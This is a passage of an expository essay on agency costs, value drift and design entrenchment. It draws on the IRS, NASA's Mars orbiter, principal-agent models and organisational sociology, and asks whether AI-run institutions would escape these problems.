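# Agency costs, value drift and entrenched design in large systems, and whether advanced AI would escape them

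## The three problems and the question about AI

Agency costs, value drift and design entrenchment are three problems of large organisations and large technical systems. Agency costs arise because the people who carry out a task have aims and knowledge of their own, so whoever delegated it gets less than they asked for. Value drift occurs when the goals a system acts on change over time in ways that the people who set them did not choose. Design entrenchment occurs when an early design choice becomes harder to change as more parts of a system come to depend on it. AI systems may come to do much of the work of firms and governments, which raises the question of whether these problems come from human workers or from size, age and complexity, whoever does the work.

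The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, has all three problems, and official auditors have documented them for decades. In 2025 it processed more than 165 million individual tax returns while its workforce fell from about 102,000 to about 74,000, according to the IRS's *National Taxpayer Advocate delivers Annual Report to Congress* (2026). It keeps taxpayers' accounts in a computer system that dates from the 1960s.

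### Agents with aims of their own

Economists call the party that delegates a task the principal and the party that carries it out the agent. A tax agency is a chain of such pairs. Congress delegates to a commissioner, the commissioner to directors and managers, and the managers to revenue officers, who decide whether to seize a taxpayer's property. Congress wants officers to judge each case on its merits and collect the tax owed. An officer may want that too, but also wants a good appraisal. The manager who writes the appraisal cannot review every case in full, but can easily count seizures, dollars and closed files. If the appraisal rests on those counts, an officer can improve it by seizing property without good cause. GAO's *IRS Personnel Administration* (1998), a report by the auditing arm of Congress, gives this as the reason IRS policy had since 1973 forbidden managers to appraise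 enforcement staff by such results.

Despite the ban, witnesses told a Senate committee in 1997 that the agency's focus on enforcement statistics was encouraging officers to take unnecessary and illegal action against taxpayers. GAO then surveyed a representative sample of staff and estimated that 75 percent of front-line employees and 81 percent of their group managers believed that enforcement results had counted in their latest appraisal. The survey measured only beliefs. When GAO read a sample of written appraisals of front-line staff, it estimated that just 9 percent contained a forbidden result. But about 70 percent of the front-line employees who held the belief traced it at least partly to what managers had told them in person, which a review of written appraisals cannot detect.

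Directors also had to certify every quarter whether anyone had broken the rule. Over two years they filed 368 certifications and reported 11 possible violations. The IRS's internal auditors found enforcement statistics in 129 of 339 appraisals of group managers and called the certification process perfunctory.

*Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) gave the standard definition of agency costs, which TheoryHub's *Agency Costs* reproduces. They are the sum of what the principal spends on monitoring, what the agent spends on "bonding" (guarantees of good conduct), and the residual loss that occurs because their interests still diverge. At the tax agency, an audit of appraisals is a monitoring cost, the hours managers spend on certificates are a bonding cost, and a seizure that should not have happened is residual loss.

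### Failure when everyone wants the same thing

Delegated work can also go wrong when no one's aims conflict. The economist Radner (2018) defines a "team" as a group of decision-makers who share interests and beliefs but control different decisions and may act on different information. Coordination costs are the group's losses from missing or garbled information.

The loss of NASA's Mars Climate Orbiter is one of the clearest cases on record. Lockheed Martin built the spacecraft and ran its day-to-day operations, while navigators at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory calculated its path. During the nine-month flight, the craft occasionally fired its thrusters to shed momentum that had built up in its flywheels, and ground software reported the size of each push to the navigators in pound-seconds. The navigators took the figures to be in newton-seconds, as the written specification required, so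 they underestimated every push by a factor of 4.45, and the small errors added up. According to NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999), the final course correction aimed for a first pass 226 kilometres above Mars. Calculations after the loss put the actual altitude at 57 kilometres, and the craft could not survive below 80.

Nobody gained from this. Some staff noticed during the spring and summer that the navigation figures disagreed, but they reported it only informally and nobody resolved it. The board's list of contributing causes includes poor communication between parts of the project, a navigation team that was too small and did not know the spacecraft, and inadequate checks on the ground software. It does not include a conflict of interest, although Lockheed Martin was a paid contractor and might have had one.

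The tax agency had the same kind of failure. In the early 1990s it spent $4 billion on new computers that could not work together because, as the Congressional Research Service's *IRS* recounts, it had neglected to draw up an overall design. Better incentives would not have supplied the missing design or converted pounds into newtons. The distinction matters for AI because AI workers with identical aims would have no agency costs among themselves but could still fail in these ways.

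### A target that displaced its purpose

Value drift at the IRS is easiest to see in its telephone service. The agency has long judged its service to taxpayers by a percentage called "Level of Service". The measure covers only one group of telephone lines. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *Taxpayer Advocate Tells Congress About IRS Hits and Misses This Tax Season*, it also excludes calls that go to automated responses and callers who hang up before they reach the queue. The Treasury and the IRS set a goal of at least 85 percent for the filing season, and the agency met it two seasons in a row.

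Meeting it required clerks to sit by the phones. The same clerks handle letters and casework, but the IRS cannot switch them smoothly between these jobs, and during filing seasons they have spent as much as 34 percent of their time waiting for calls. In the 2023 season, they waited nearly 1.3 million hours. Erin Collins, the National Taxpayer Advocate, an official inside the IRS who reports to Congress on taxpayers' behalf, calculated that clerks could have closed more than 1.5 million cases in that time, based on that year's average of 1.21 cases an hour. She accepts that some idle time is unavoidable. Still, in 2025 hundreds of thousands of identity theft victims were waiting an average of more than 21 months for the agency to resolve their cases.

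A high score is also a poor measure of the help callers get. According to National Taxpayers Union's *New Report on Poor IRS Service*, inspectors who listened in on 200 calls during the 2025 season found critical shortcomings in 52 of them.

A clerk who waits by a silent phone is doing what management asked, so agency costs are the wrong description, at least at that level. The problem is value drift in the goal, even though officials chose the 85 percent target, because they adopted it to measure service and it came to determine where staff worked. *Taxpayer Advocate points out problems with IRS taxpayer telephone service* quotes Collins as saying that the measure had "taken on outsized importance" and led the agency to neglect other telephone lines and paper mail.

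### The master file

The old computer system, the Individual Master File, records each taxpayer's returns, payments, refunds and adjustments, and updates them in overnight batches. The IRS (2026) lists more than two dozen connections between the file and other systems in a May 2026 privacy assessment, including systems that handle liens and taxpayer notices, as well as links to the Census Bureau and the Social Security Administration. The file is connected, directly or indirectly, to hundreds of other IRS applications, according to Government Executive's *IRS lacks transparent plans to leverage tech* (2026).

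Those connections make the design hard to change. Modularity is the degree to which one can change one part of a system without changing the others, and it can be high in one respect and low in another. The IRS gave the master file new hardware in 2023, but replacing the programs has been far slower. GAO's *Information Technology* describes an effort of well over a decade, with suspensions along the way. Engineers spent years translating code from COBOL, a programming language of the same era as the file, into Java. Nextgov/FCW's *IRS will stick with legacy processing system for the upcoming tax season* (2024) explains that they then ran the same tax returns through the old and new programs to compare the results. The agency chose to continue these comparisons for another tax season before switching over.

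The comparison was necessary because everything downstream depends on the old programs' output. TIGTA (2024), the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, made matching outputs a condition of the project's success, so the replacement had to begin by reproducing the old design's behaviour. TIGTA also reported that a six-month delay could cost up to $70 million. The new processing engine went into production in 2025, with more work to do.

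### How the problems feed one another

Rules against agency costs can become entrenched too. The IRS ban on judging staff by enforcement results began as an internal policy. Congress wrote it into law for collection staff in 1988 and extended it, along with the quarterly certificates, in 1998. The law also requires an annual audit. By September 2024 the ban covered 37,062 employees, and the inspector general had carried out 26 annual reviews. The latest, TIGTA's *Fiscal Year 2025 Statutory Audit of Compliance With Legal Guidelines* (2025), examined 3,598 appraisal files from three parts of the agency and found no forbidden use of results. It found 29 cases of missing or improperly signed forms and 21 missed certificates, though the IRS disputed the finding on certificates.

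This could mean that the rule works. The three previous audits had found 12, 13 and 7 real violations, so there was something to guard against. But mandatory briefings, an automated certification process and a yearly audit now depend on the rule, and officials who thought of a better safeguard would have to dismantle all of that and persuade Congress to amend the statute.

Entrenched measures can hold a drifted goal in place. Collins describes a loop created by the telephone target. While clerks wait for calls, cases go unresolved, so taxpayers call again or send duplicate letters, and the extra calls put more pressure on the phones. Old designs also raise coordination costs. A clerk who answers a call may have to search several systems for one taxpayer's data, and the IRS has been trying to bring that data together on a single screen since Barack Obama's second term.

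### What kind of worker an AI system is

A trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights, and a large model has billions of them. Training adjusts the weights little by little until the model's outputs score well on some measure. The developer usually then freezes them, so they don't change when the model answers a question or does a task. Anyone who has the file can copy it exactly and run as many copies as the available computers allow. When clerks left the IRS in 2025, the agency replaced some of them with less experienced people, whereas a copy of a model starts with everything in the original's weights.

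Copies can diverge in two ways. The more ordinary way is through context, the material in front of a particular copy while it works: its instructions, the documents it has opened, messages from others, and its own work so far. Suppose a tax agency gives one copy a letter from a victim of identity theft and another a memo about the telephone target. The two copies may rank the same case differently, even though their weights are identical. Even with identical contexts they may diverge a little, since the software usually picks each next word partly at random. When the job ends, the context disappears unless someone saves it or the copy has written notes for later use.

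Copies also diverge through further training, which changes the weights and so produces a new file. A model that the agency trained further on its own past decisions would behave differently in every later task, whatever the context. If someone has kept the old file, the operator can reset a working copy by replacing it with a fresh copy of a saved and tested state. A reset discards whatever the working copy had picked up since then, useful or harmful. Some of the literature discusses the same operations for emulations, which are hypothetical software copies of particular human brains.

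Many copies of a model can work together, or alongside different models, in what engineers call a multi-agent system. One agent might read a tax return, another compare it with the employer's wage report, and a third draft the letter. Each sees only part of the case, so even if they share every aim, they are at best a team in Radner's sense and can still make the kind of error that destroyed the orbiter.

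### The question and three answers

The tax agency is already heading this way. Its leaders want to use generative AI to convert the old code into modern languages, and in their budget request they count on technology to make up for lost staff, though an April 2026 article in Government Executive quotes one employee as saying that "they don't have the right tools for us yet". Heckman (2026) reports in *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce* that by October the agency's head was calling for AI to come first.

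If AI systems took over most of the work of clerks, managers and programmers, would agency costs, value drift and design entrenchment disappear? The economist Robin Hanson argues that these problems would persist, because complex systems lose their ability to adapt as they accumulate adaptations, a decay he calls rot. Another view is that copying and testing would remove the problems, at least in institutions committed enough to removing them. *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that AI-run institutions could hold to a chosen set of values for millions of years. A third view is that AI would make agency problems worse, because people would delegate more and more to agents whose work they could not judge. Hanson disputes this in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, a reply to the AI researcher Paul Christiano.

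## Why delegated work falls short of what was asked

Hanson's case against Christiano relies on a theory that economists developed for human managers and employees. Jensen and Meckling, who split agency costs into monitoring, bonding and residual loss, began with a simple case in which a woman who runs her own firm sells part of it to outsiders and stays on as manager.

### What a part-owner pays for waste

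When a manager owns the whole firm, every pound she spends on thicker carpets, or on overpaying a supplier who is a friend, costs her a pound. She stops when the last pound buys a pound's worth of enjoyment. If she sells half the shares, a wasted pound costs her only 50 pence and the outside shareholders lose the rest, so she keeps spending until the last pound is worth just 50 pence to her. If she had kept 95 percent of the shares, she would stop at 95 pence.

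Suppose the firm is worth £1 million if it spends nothing on such comforts, and that she values them, in pounds, at 200 times the square root of what the firm spends. As sole owner she spends £10,000, which leaves the firm worth £990,000. After selling half the firm she spends £40,000, which leaves it worth £960,000. The £30,000 drop is the residual loss. She gets £20,000 of enjoyment from the extra spending, so the other £10,000 benefits nobody.

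If the outside buyers foresee the extra spending, she pays for all of it. Buyers who expect her to spend £40,000 will offer £480,000 for half the firm instead of £495,000. The value of her own half also falls to £480,000, so she loses the full £30,000. Jensen and Meckling prove that this holds whenever buyers forecast the manager's behaviour correctly.

The manager therefore has a reason to want restraints on herself. In the example, she would pay up to £10,000 for an auditor who could reliably hold her to the old level of spending. Jensen and Meckling use this to explain why firms voluntarily provide accounts to shareholders and lenders and hire independent auditors to vouch for them. She might still sell without any restraint if she had a good enough use for the £480,000. Agency costs are losses relative to a world where monitoring is free, so their existence does not show that anyone has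 made a mistake.

Jensen and Meckling used comforts only as an illustration. They thought the most important loss probably came from reduced effort, because a manager with a smaller stake has less reason to look for new ventures or learn about new technologies. They also expected agency costs at every level of an organisation, since managers cannot perfectly control the people below them either.

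### Paying for effort that nobody can see

Unlike spending on carpets, effort often leaves no record. In economists' standard model of hidden effort, a worker chooses an effort level, *e*, and the employer sees only output. Output equals effort plus luck, which averages zero and has variance *s*². The employer pays a fixed sum *a* plus a share *b* of output.

Effort costs the worker *ce*²/2, so each extra unit is harder than the last. The worker also dislikes risk, and a larger *b* exposes their pay to more luck. With the usual assumptions (normally distributed luck and a constant aversion to risk, *r*), bearing that risk costs the worker the equivalent of *rb*²*s*²/2. The worker's net gain is therefore

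*a* + *be* − *ce*²/2 − *rb*²*s*²/2.

One more unit of effort earns the worker *b* and costs *ce*, so the worker chooses *e* = *b*/*c*. The employer, who does not mind risk, keeps the output minus the pay. When we add the two parties' gains, the pay cancels out, which leaves a total surplus of

*b*/*c* − *b*²/(2*c*) − *rb*²*s*²/2.

A larger *b* draws out more effort but loads more risk onto the worker. The surplus is greatest where its derivative, 1/*c* − *b*/*c* − *rbs*², is zero. That gives the best incentive rate:

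*b* = 1/(1 + *rcs*²).

At that rate the surplus is *b*/(2*c*). An employer who could see effort would ask for the ideal amount, 1/*c*, and pay a fixed wage, for a surplus of 1/(2*c*). So *b* is also the fraction of the possible surplus that remains under delegation.

When *rcs*² = 1, the best rate is one half, and half of the possible surplus is lost. A quarter is lost because the worker makes only half the ideal effort, and another quarter because the worker bears risk. The employer cannot do better by raising the rate. If the worker kept all the output (*b* = 1), effort would be ideal, but the cost of risk would cancel the entire surplus. With a flat wage (*b* = 0), the worker would bear no risk but would make no effort.

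Better measurement reduces the loss. If the employer could cut the variance of the noise to a tenth, the best rate would rise to about 0.91 and the loss would shrink to about 9 percent. The loss also disappears if the worker is indifferent to risk, because the employer can then sell them the job for a fixed fee and let them keep whatever they produce. AI agents need not dislike risk as people do, which is one reason it isn't obvious how to apply the model to them.

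### Tasks that compete for the same hours

In this model a better measure always justifies stronger incentives. Holmström and Milgrom (1991) showed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that following this rule can be a mistake when the employer can measure only some parts of a job.

Suppose a clerk divides a 40-hour week between telephone calls and letters. The office can count the calls but cannot judge the letters. It needs both, so let the value of the week's work be the hours on calls multiplied by the hours on letters. On a flat wage, the clerk has no reason to prefer either task and splits the time evenly, as asked. The value is 20 × 20, or 400. Now the office adds a bonus for each call. However small the bonus is, an hour on calls pays more than an hour on letters, so a clerk who cares only about pay spends all 40 hours on calls and the value falls to zero.

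The best bonus in this example is zero, even though the office measures calls without error. The one-task model would have recommended the strongest possible incentive. A real clerk might care about the letters or fear complaints, and would then keep working on them despite some bonus for calls. But whenever two tasks draw on the same time and attention, rewarding one in effect penalizes doing the other.

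Holmström and Milgrom used the model to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they could measure some of the work. A school that paid teachers by pupils' test scores, for instance, might get less teaching of anything the tests left out. Employers can also give the measurable tasks to some workers and the unmeasurable ones to others, so that strong incentives for the measurable tasks take no time away from the rest. The tax agency's ban on appraising revenue officers by seizures follows the same logic. An organisation that keeps such a measure for years may also forget what the measure was for, which is a form of value drift.

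### Losses along a chain of command

A large organisation delegates many times over. Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, argued that control leaks away at each step and that this limits how large a firm can profitably grow. If each layer passes on 90 percent of the intention it receives, two layers pass on 81 percent, and six pass on 0.9⁶, or about 53 percent. Small differences in the rate matter a great deal:

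| Share passed on by each layer | After 3 layers | After 6 layers | After 10 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 74% | 60% |
| 90% | 73% | 53% | 35% |
| 80% | 51% | 26% | 11% |

This could cap the size of a firm. Suppose each manager has seven subordinates, each layer passes on 90 percent of what the top intended, and a worker who did exactly what the top intended would produce twice their wage. This example leaves out managers' pay. With six layers, the firm has about 118,000 workers at the bottom, and each produces 1.06 times their wage. A seventh layer would multiply the workforce by seven but reduce each worker's output to 0.96 times their wage, so the firm would lose money on every worker. If each layer passed on 95 percent, the firm could have thirteen layers before adding another would cause a loss.

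Real hierarchies are fairly shallow. Canbäck's *Bureaucratic Limits of Firm Size*, a summary of a 2002 doctoral thesis, found no more than ten levels in any of the American businesses it examined. This is consistent with Williamson's argument but weak evidence for it, because firms have other reasons to stay shallow, such as the cost of managers.

The 90 percent figure also combines agency costs, which arise when a manager bends an order to suit themselves, with coordination costs, which arise when a manager misunderstands it. Both compound in the same way down the chain, so even perfectly loyal agents could lose half of what the people at the top intended.

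The arithmetic, however, holds only if losses multiply, which requires each layer to start from the damaged version it receives and damage it further in the same direction. If layers are as likely to overshoot as to undershoot, their errors partly cancel, and the typical error after six layers is about 2.4 times the error after one. The Mars orbiter's errors, though, all ran in the same direction. Some information can bypass the chain altogether, since a chief executive can write to all staff directly or send someone to look at the work.

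Calvo and Wellisz, in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm* (1978), showed that whether loss of control limits a firm's size depends on how supervision works. Suppose people work only while watched, and know when they are being watched. If a director watches a supervisor 90 percent of the time, the supervisor works 90 percent of the time. If the supervisor, while working, watches subordinates at most 90 percent of the time, they do at most 81 percent of the intended work. The losses multiply with each level, as Williamson supposed, and may limit the size of the firm.

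Employees who cannot tell when they are being watched, and who have enough to lose, will work all the time even if their supervisor watches for only part of it. Each layer of the hierarchy can then do its full job, so the number of layers does not limit the size of the firm. Firms may still have to pay more at higher ranks to people who are essentially identical, because a supervisor who slacks off does more damage. Full effort at every layer depends on checks that reveal whether someone has done the work, which is hard when the work is a judgement or a piece of research.

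### What audits changed in Indonesia

An audit by central government bypasses the chain of command, but auditors are agents too. If they take bribes, more audits may only move money from one official to another. Olken tested this in *Monitoring Corruption* (2007) with an experiment in 608 villages in East and Central Java, where there was a great deal of corruption. Each village was about to surface a dirt road with sand, rock and gravel. A typical grant for this work was about $8,800, more than the average village's annual budget.

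Ordinarily a village had about a 4 percent chance of a central audit. Olken chose some subdistricts at random, and officials there learned that an audit was certain after the funds had been allocated but before construction began. The auditors would read out their findings at an open village meeting. To measure theft independently of the auditors, engineers dug ten core samples from each finished road to estimate how much material it contained, asked suppliers about prices, and interviewed villagers about wages. Olken counted the difference between the village's accounts and the engineers' cost estimate as missing spending. Some material is always lost without theft, such as sand that blows off the truck, so the team also built four short test roads to measure this loss.

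The share of road spending that was missing was 27.7 percent in villages without the guaranteed audit and 19.2 percent in villages with it. The difference was just short of conventional statistical significance, but was significant when Olken included culverts, retaining walls and other works built alongside the roads. One version of the road analysis gave a smaller effect, 4.8 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. Overall, Olken estimates that the guaranteed audit reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, or roughly 30 percent. The percentages for each group are less certain than the difference between them, because they depend on estimates of normal wastage from test roads.

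The villages' reported prices were close to the real ones. Nearly all the missing money was hidden by overstating quantities, such as by listing gravel in the accounts that never went into the road. This makes sense for someone stealing money, because anyone can look up the price of gravel but few people will dig up a road to see how much is there.

Villages audited during construction did not do measurably better than those still waiting for their audit. The effect seems to have come from the expectation of an audit, as in Calvo and Wellisz's model, rather than from any correction the auditors imposed.

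Still, almost a fifth of the money was missing even where an audit was certain. Villages that scored better on the auditors' administrative checklist also had less missing spending in the engineers' survey, so the auditors were not simply incompetent or corrupt. But they rarely found proof of theft. They reported problems in 90 percent of villages, and most were procedural: half the villages kept their daily ledger incorrectly, 38 percent had not followed the tendering rules, and 17 percent had too few receipts. Officials could explain away any of these, and prosecutions of village officials were rare. Elections seem to have mattered more. Olken estimated that an audit reduced missing spending to about 6 percent where the village head faced re-election within two years.

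When officials expected an audit, they also gave more project jobs to their relatives, which the auditors did not check. Olken treats this as suggestive evidence that officials replaced one kind of corruption with another, much as Holmström and Milgrom's clerk shifts towards whatever work pays. A more innocent explanation is that officials who wanted a good road hired people they could trust.

Olken also tested monitoring by villagers. In some villages, the team distributed 300 or 500 invitations to the meetings where officials accounted for the money, and attendance rose by about 40 percent. On average, this had no measurable effect on missing spending. Less money went missing from wages, which villagers had a personal reason to watch, but not from materials, which made up most of the budget.

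That average may hide an interaction between the two treatments. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020), in *Monitoring Corruption*, re-examined the experiment and found that participation by villagers substantially reduced missing spending where there was no audit, but found no such effect where there was one. They argue that people put less effort into watching officials when they believe the government is already doing it. An organisation that adds a second monitor may therefore get much less than twice the monitoring.

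### Waste that brings officials no gain

Indonesian officials who billed for missing gravel could keep the money, but much public money is wasted without enriching anyone. In *Active and passive waste in government spending*, Bandiera, Prat and Valletti (2009) studied how Italian ministries, councils, universities and health authorities bought standard goods, and found that some consistently paid more than others for equivalent items. They call waste active when the official who decides on the purchase benefits from it, and passive when the official does not. The working-paper version gives bribery as an example of active waste and red tape as an example of passive waste.

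Prices alone cannot distinguish bribery from poor information, because a bribed official and a badly informed one may both overpay for the same desk. To separate them, the economists used the arrival of Consip, a central purchasing agency that Italy established in 2000. Consip negotiated fixed prices with suppliers, and public bodies could then order at those prices. Most were free to buy elsewhere for much of the period, and even when they were required to use Consip, they could usually claim that its products did not suit them.

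An official who takes bribes from a supplier would lose them by switching to Consip, so bodies that overpay because of corruption should tend not to use it. Officials who overpay out of ignorance or because of cumbersome rules would lose nothing by switching. If the bodies that usually pay the most are also the most eager to use Consip, their waste is probably passive, meaning that officials don't gain from it. On this reasoning, Bandiera and colleagues attributed 83 percent of the waste they estimated to passive causes.

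In *Indirect Savings from Public Procurement Centralization*, Lotti, Muço and colleagues (2023) went back to the same survey, which covers 6,068 purchases of 21 goods by 208 public bodies between 1999 and 2005. They found that once Consip had entered the market for a product, the prices public bodies paid outside Consip fell too, by 22 percent on average.

There were two likely reasons. A buyer could threaten to switch to Consip, or could use Consip's published price to learn what the product ought to cost. The threat works only while Consip has an active agreement for the product, but the buyer still knows the price after the agreement expires. Prices outside Consip did not seem to change when agreements began or ended, which suggests that buyers saved by learning the price. The savings also came mainly from complicated products such as laptops, projectors and fax machines, and from less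 competent buyers, who had the most to learn.

This finding complicates the estimate of how much buyers saved by using the agency itself. Bandiera and colleagues put the saving at 28 percent, but they compared Consip's customers with outside buyers whose prices had already fallen because of Consip. When Lotti and colleagues corrected for this, the saving rose to 37 percent, but it fell to 20 percent when they also accounted for brands.

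Not all passive waste is a coordination cost. Some of it is a hidden-effort problem, because officials who don't compare prices save themselves some trouble even if they receive no bribe. A published price helps with this by making comparison easy, and it may also discourage corruption by making inflated prices look suspicious. Still, the pattern across goods and buyers suggests that many officials overpaid because they did not know the right price, a mistake that a completely loyal official with the same information could have made. But the evidence covers goods that are easy to compare, and bribes may account for a larger share of the waste in construction or defence contracts.

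### Cheaper monitoring and who owns the truck

An employer who cannot watch an agent can sometimes make the agent an owner. *The Lessons of Michael C. Jensen* (2025) restates a central idea in Jensen's work, that organisations take different forms partly because each form limits different conflicts of interest. If that is right, a cheaper way to watch people should change who owns what.

In American trucking, drivers sometimes prefer to drive fast and then take a long break, which gets the cargo there on time but wears out the truck. A driver who owns the truck pays for the wear, so has a reason to drive steadily. But an owner can also refuse a job and take the truck elsewhere, a right the industry calls "no forced dispatch". The company's dispatcher may therefore have to haggle over each return load, often when no other truck is nearby. A company that owns the truck avoids much of this haggling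 but has to worry about how its drivers treat the truck.

On-board computers, which spread in the late 1980s and early 1990s, addressed the driving problem. The simplest, at about $500, recorded speed, acceleration and fuel use for the company to inspect when the truck returned. Systems costing $3,000 to $4,000 could also report the truck's position and exchange messages with the driver. Baker and Hubbard reasoned in *Contractibility and Asset Ownership* (2004) that these machines would remove a major advantage of driver ownership but would not reduce the losses from haggling. They therefore expected companies to take over more of the trucks.

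Baker and Hubbard used census surveys of 19,308 trucks in 1987, when hardly any had on-board computers, and 35,204 in 1992, when about a fifth did. Over those five years, the share of trucks driven by their owners fell from 14.6 to 10.1 percent. To test whether the computers contributed, they grouped trucks by state, cargo, trailer type and distance. Driver ownership fell most in the groups that adopted the most computers, and the spread of computers was associated with slightly more than a quarter of the overall fall.

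The details fit the explanation. The link was stronger for long hauls than for medium ones, and long hauls give drivers more opportunity to speed and then rest. It was also stronger for trailers that could pick up a return load, where the company had more to gain from ending the haggling. Trucks with computers used less fuel, and the difference was larger among company drivers than among drivers who owned their trucks, who already had a reason to drive carefully.

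The evidence of causation is weaker than in Indonesia because companies chose where to install the computers. Some other change, such as a growing supply of return loads, could have encouraged both computer use and company ownership. For short hauls the relationship was reversed, which Baker and Hubbard attribute to a bias from grouping the trucks. Their main estimate uses the 426 of 3,676 groups that had both kinds of driver in both years. A simpler calculation using all the groups showed almost no effect, though nearly half of them had no driver-owners in either year and so could not show a decline.

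If their interpretation is correct, cheaper monitoring made trucking firms larger because they subcontracted less work to independent drivers. But the effect depends on which problem a technology solves. In a companion study, *Make Versus Buy in Trucking*, Baker and Hubbard (2003) examined whether shippers use their own trucks or hire a carrier. They found that the features that improved drivers' incentives pushed work towards shippers' own fleets, while those that helped dispatchers coordinate trucks pushed it towards outside carriers.

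## How the goals of organisations drift

Models of delegation usually take the principal's goal as given and describe how much of it reaches the people who do the work. But goals change, and an organisation can move far from its original aims even if its staff are loyal and well supervised. Staff may come to value a rule more than its purpose. Leaders may put their own position first, or look for a new goal once the organisation has achieved the old one. Whenever people leave, newcomers have to learn the goal from those who remain.

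### Rules that become ends

The clerk in Holmström and Milgrom's model neglects letters because calls pay better, and would stop neglecting them if the bonus ended. Merton (1957), in *Social Theory and Social Structure*, describes officials who would keep following a rule without such an incentive, because they have come to care about the rule itself. In an essay first published in 1940, he argues that a large office needs reliable staff, so it teaches them to feel strongly about following its rules. It tends to teach more devotion than the work requires, much as an engineer designs a bridge to bear more than its expected load. Officials then become loyal to the rules rather than their purpose, and apply them even in cases that nobody foresaw when the rules were written. Sociologists call this goal displacement.

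Merton's example is Bernt Balchen, the Norwegian pilot who flew Admiral Byrd over the South Pole. Balchen had declared in 1927 that he intended to become an American citizen, which required five years of continuous residence. Officials held that he had interrupted his residence by going to Antarctica, although he had travelled on an American ship and stayed at an American base. They would not count the base as American soil because doing so meant taking a position on an international question outside their authority. The case is good evidence that a rule can defeat its purpose, but weaker evidence that the officials' values had changed, since someone who disliked the outcome might have felt bound to make the same ruling.

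Careers strengthen officials' attachment to rules. Promotion by seniority and a secure pension reward caution, and colleagues who rise together tend to defend one another. Merton accepted that officials resist change partly to protect these advantages, but he thought pride in their craft was perhaps more important. If so, better incentives would do little to reverse goal displacement, because officials are not giving up the purpose for a reward. A stable organisation may still have lost its aims. Merton's earlier *Social Structure and Anomie* describes an extreme case in which members forget the original purpose altogether and the group is very stable.

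### Leaders who stay in office

Robert Michels, a sociologist, belonged to the German Social Democratic Party from 1902 to 1907 and saw its elected officials come to control the members they were meant to serve. *Oligarchy*, a selection from his 1911 book on political parties, describes how hard early labour organisations had tried to prevent this. Leagues of Italian farm workers required a leader to win four-fifths of the vote, and to get written authority signed by every member before negotiating over wages. Many English unions chose delegates by rotation or by lot.

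Such methods worked only while the organisations were small. As their duties grew more complicated, delegates needed legal knowledge and skill in public speaking, which a lottery could not guarantee. Members could no longer follow everything their delegates did, and settled for summary reports. Delegates who had held office for a while came to regard it as theirs by right.

Officials also had more to lose. In 1906 the German party opened a school in Berlin to train officials for the party and the unions. Of its 141 students in 1910–11, 52 were already established employees of the labour movement, 49 found jobs in it as soon as the course ended, and 40 had to go back to manual work. Michels noticed that those who went back tended to resent the party. Jacobin's *Robert Michels Was a Flawed Theorist of Political Oligarchy* (2024) points out that paid office offered former workers relative affluence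 and a rise in social class. An official with that much at stake has a reason to avoid any action that might endanger the party, even if its programme calls for it.

At first this is only an agency cost, since the leaders serve themselves at the members' expense. It becomes value drift when they use their control of the party's committees and training to make their own caution the party's policy. Michels believed that every large organisation would come to be ruled by a few, a claim called the iron law of oligarchy. His main evidence was a single party that he had left, and *Oligarchy, Iron Law of* traces the theory to his experience as a frustrated idealist.

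A century later, wikis, which are websites that volunteers write together, made it possible to test the idea on hundreds of organisations. Shaw and Hill (2014), in *Laboratories of Oligarchy?*, analysed every edit to 683 large wikis between 2004 and 2010. Each time the number of registered contributors grew by a factor of about 2.7, the odds that a wiki would appoint a new administrator fell by 19 percent. Administrators also deleted more of the work of experienced contributors as wikis grew, even allowing for how much those contributors wrote. Shaw and Hill took this as a sign that the leaders' interests had diverged from the members', but larger wikis may instead have had higher standards.

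The pattern was an average, and some wikis stayed more democratic than others. *Deconstructing written rules and hierarchy in peer produced software communities* (2022) found that the projects of the Apache Software Foundation had more rules for ordinary participants than for administrators, but that the rules for participants were no more restrictive. People can apply fair written rules unfairly, so this is only weak evidence against Michels. The evidence as a whole supports a tendency towards oligarchy, but not an iron law.

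### A charity that achieved its aim

President Franklin Roosevelt created the National Foundation for Infantile Paralysis in 1938 to fight polio. Under his former law partner Basil O'Connor, it built up 3,100 county chapters and raised tens of millions of dollars, mostly in small gifts. In 1951 Jonas Salk, one of the scientists it funded, began to develop a vaccine. O'Connor saw that success would leave the foundation without a purpose. *Marching to a Different Mission* (Baghdady and Maddock, 2008) describes how he recruited Melvin Glasser to think about the foundation's future.

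The foundation commissioned surveys in early 1954, more than a year before the results of the vaccine trial came out. Gallup questioned 2,000 members of the public, and Columbia University researchers interviewed another 1,000 along with 234 chapter leaders. The surveys suggested that the foundation could probably take on other health problems if it kept its local chapters and middle-class volunteers. Glasser then wrote 28 criteria for a new programme. One essential criterion was that the problem should threaten people of every region and class, which suited an organisation that depended on small donations.

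Glasser considered ageing a huge public health problem, but O'Connor thought it would not interest the chapters. With mental illness, the worry was that volunteers would have little useful to do. Birth defects and arthritis seemed better choices because, like polio, they crippled children and called for similar rehabilitation. *Defining preventable birth defects* (Dron, 2025) quotes a 1954 letter in which Glasser told O'Connor that research needed to offer only a slight promise of success, since donors' "fantasy hope" would supply the rest. Staff also knew that the foundation would have to refuse care to the largest group of children with birth defects, whom medicine could not yet help.

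O'Connor announced the new programme in July 1958. Donations had peaked at more than $64 million in 1954 and begun to fall even before the trial results, and they kept falling for a decade. By 1959 the chapters in half the states were insolvent, and the next year O'Connor stopped paying polio patients' medical bills. Donations began to rise again only in 1965, after the foundation had given up arthritis to concentrate on birth defects, and did not return to their 1954 peak until the 1980s. The foundation survives as the March of Dimes, which works for the health of mothers and babies.

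Sociologists call such a change goal succession. David Sills, a member of the Columbia team, wrote a book about the foundation in 1957, before it announced its new purpose. In *The Volunteers*, a review of the book, Anderson singled out its discussion of what happens to an organisation that has done its job.

It is debatable whether this was value drift. O'Connor had helped found the organisation, and he chose its new purpose openly, after more planning than any comparable charity had ever done. But the donors and volunteers who had joined to defeat polio did not choose it, and many left. O'Connor and Glasser also started from the foundation's chapters, volunteers and fundraising methods and looked for a disease to suit them, so what the foundation already had helped to determine its new purpose. That purpose may still have been a good one. The foundation went on to support research at the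 Salk Institute and called for a network of intensive care units for newborn babies.

### How copying errors add up

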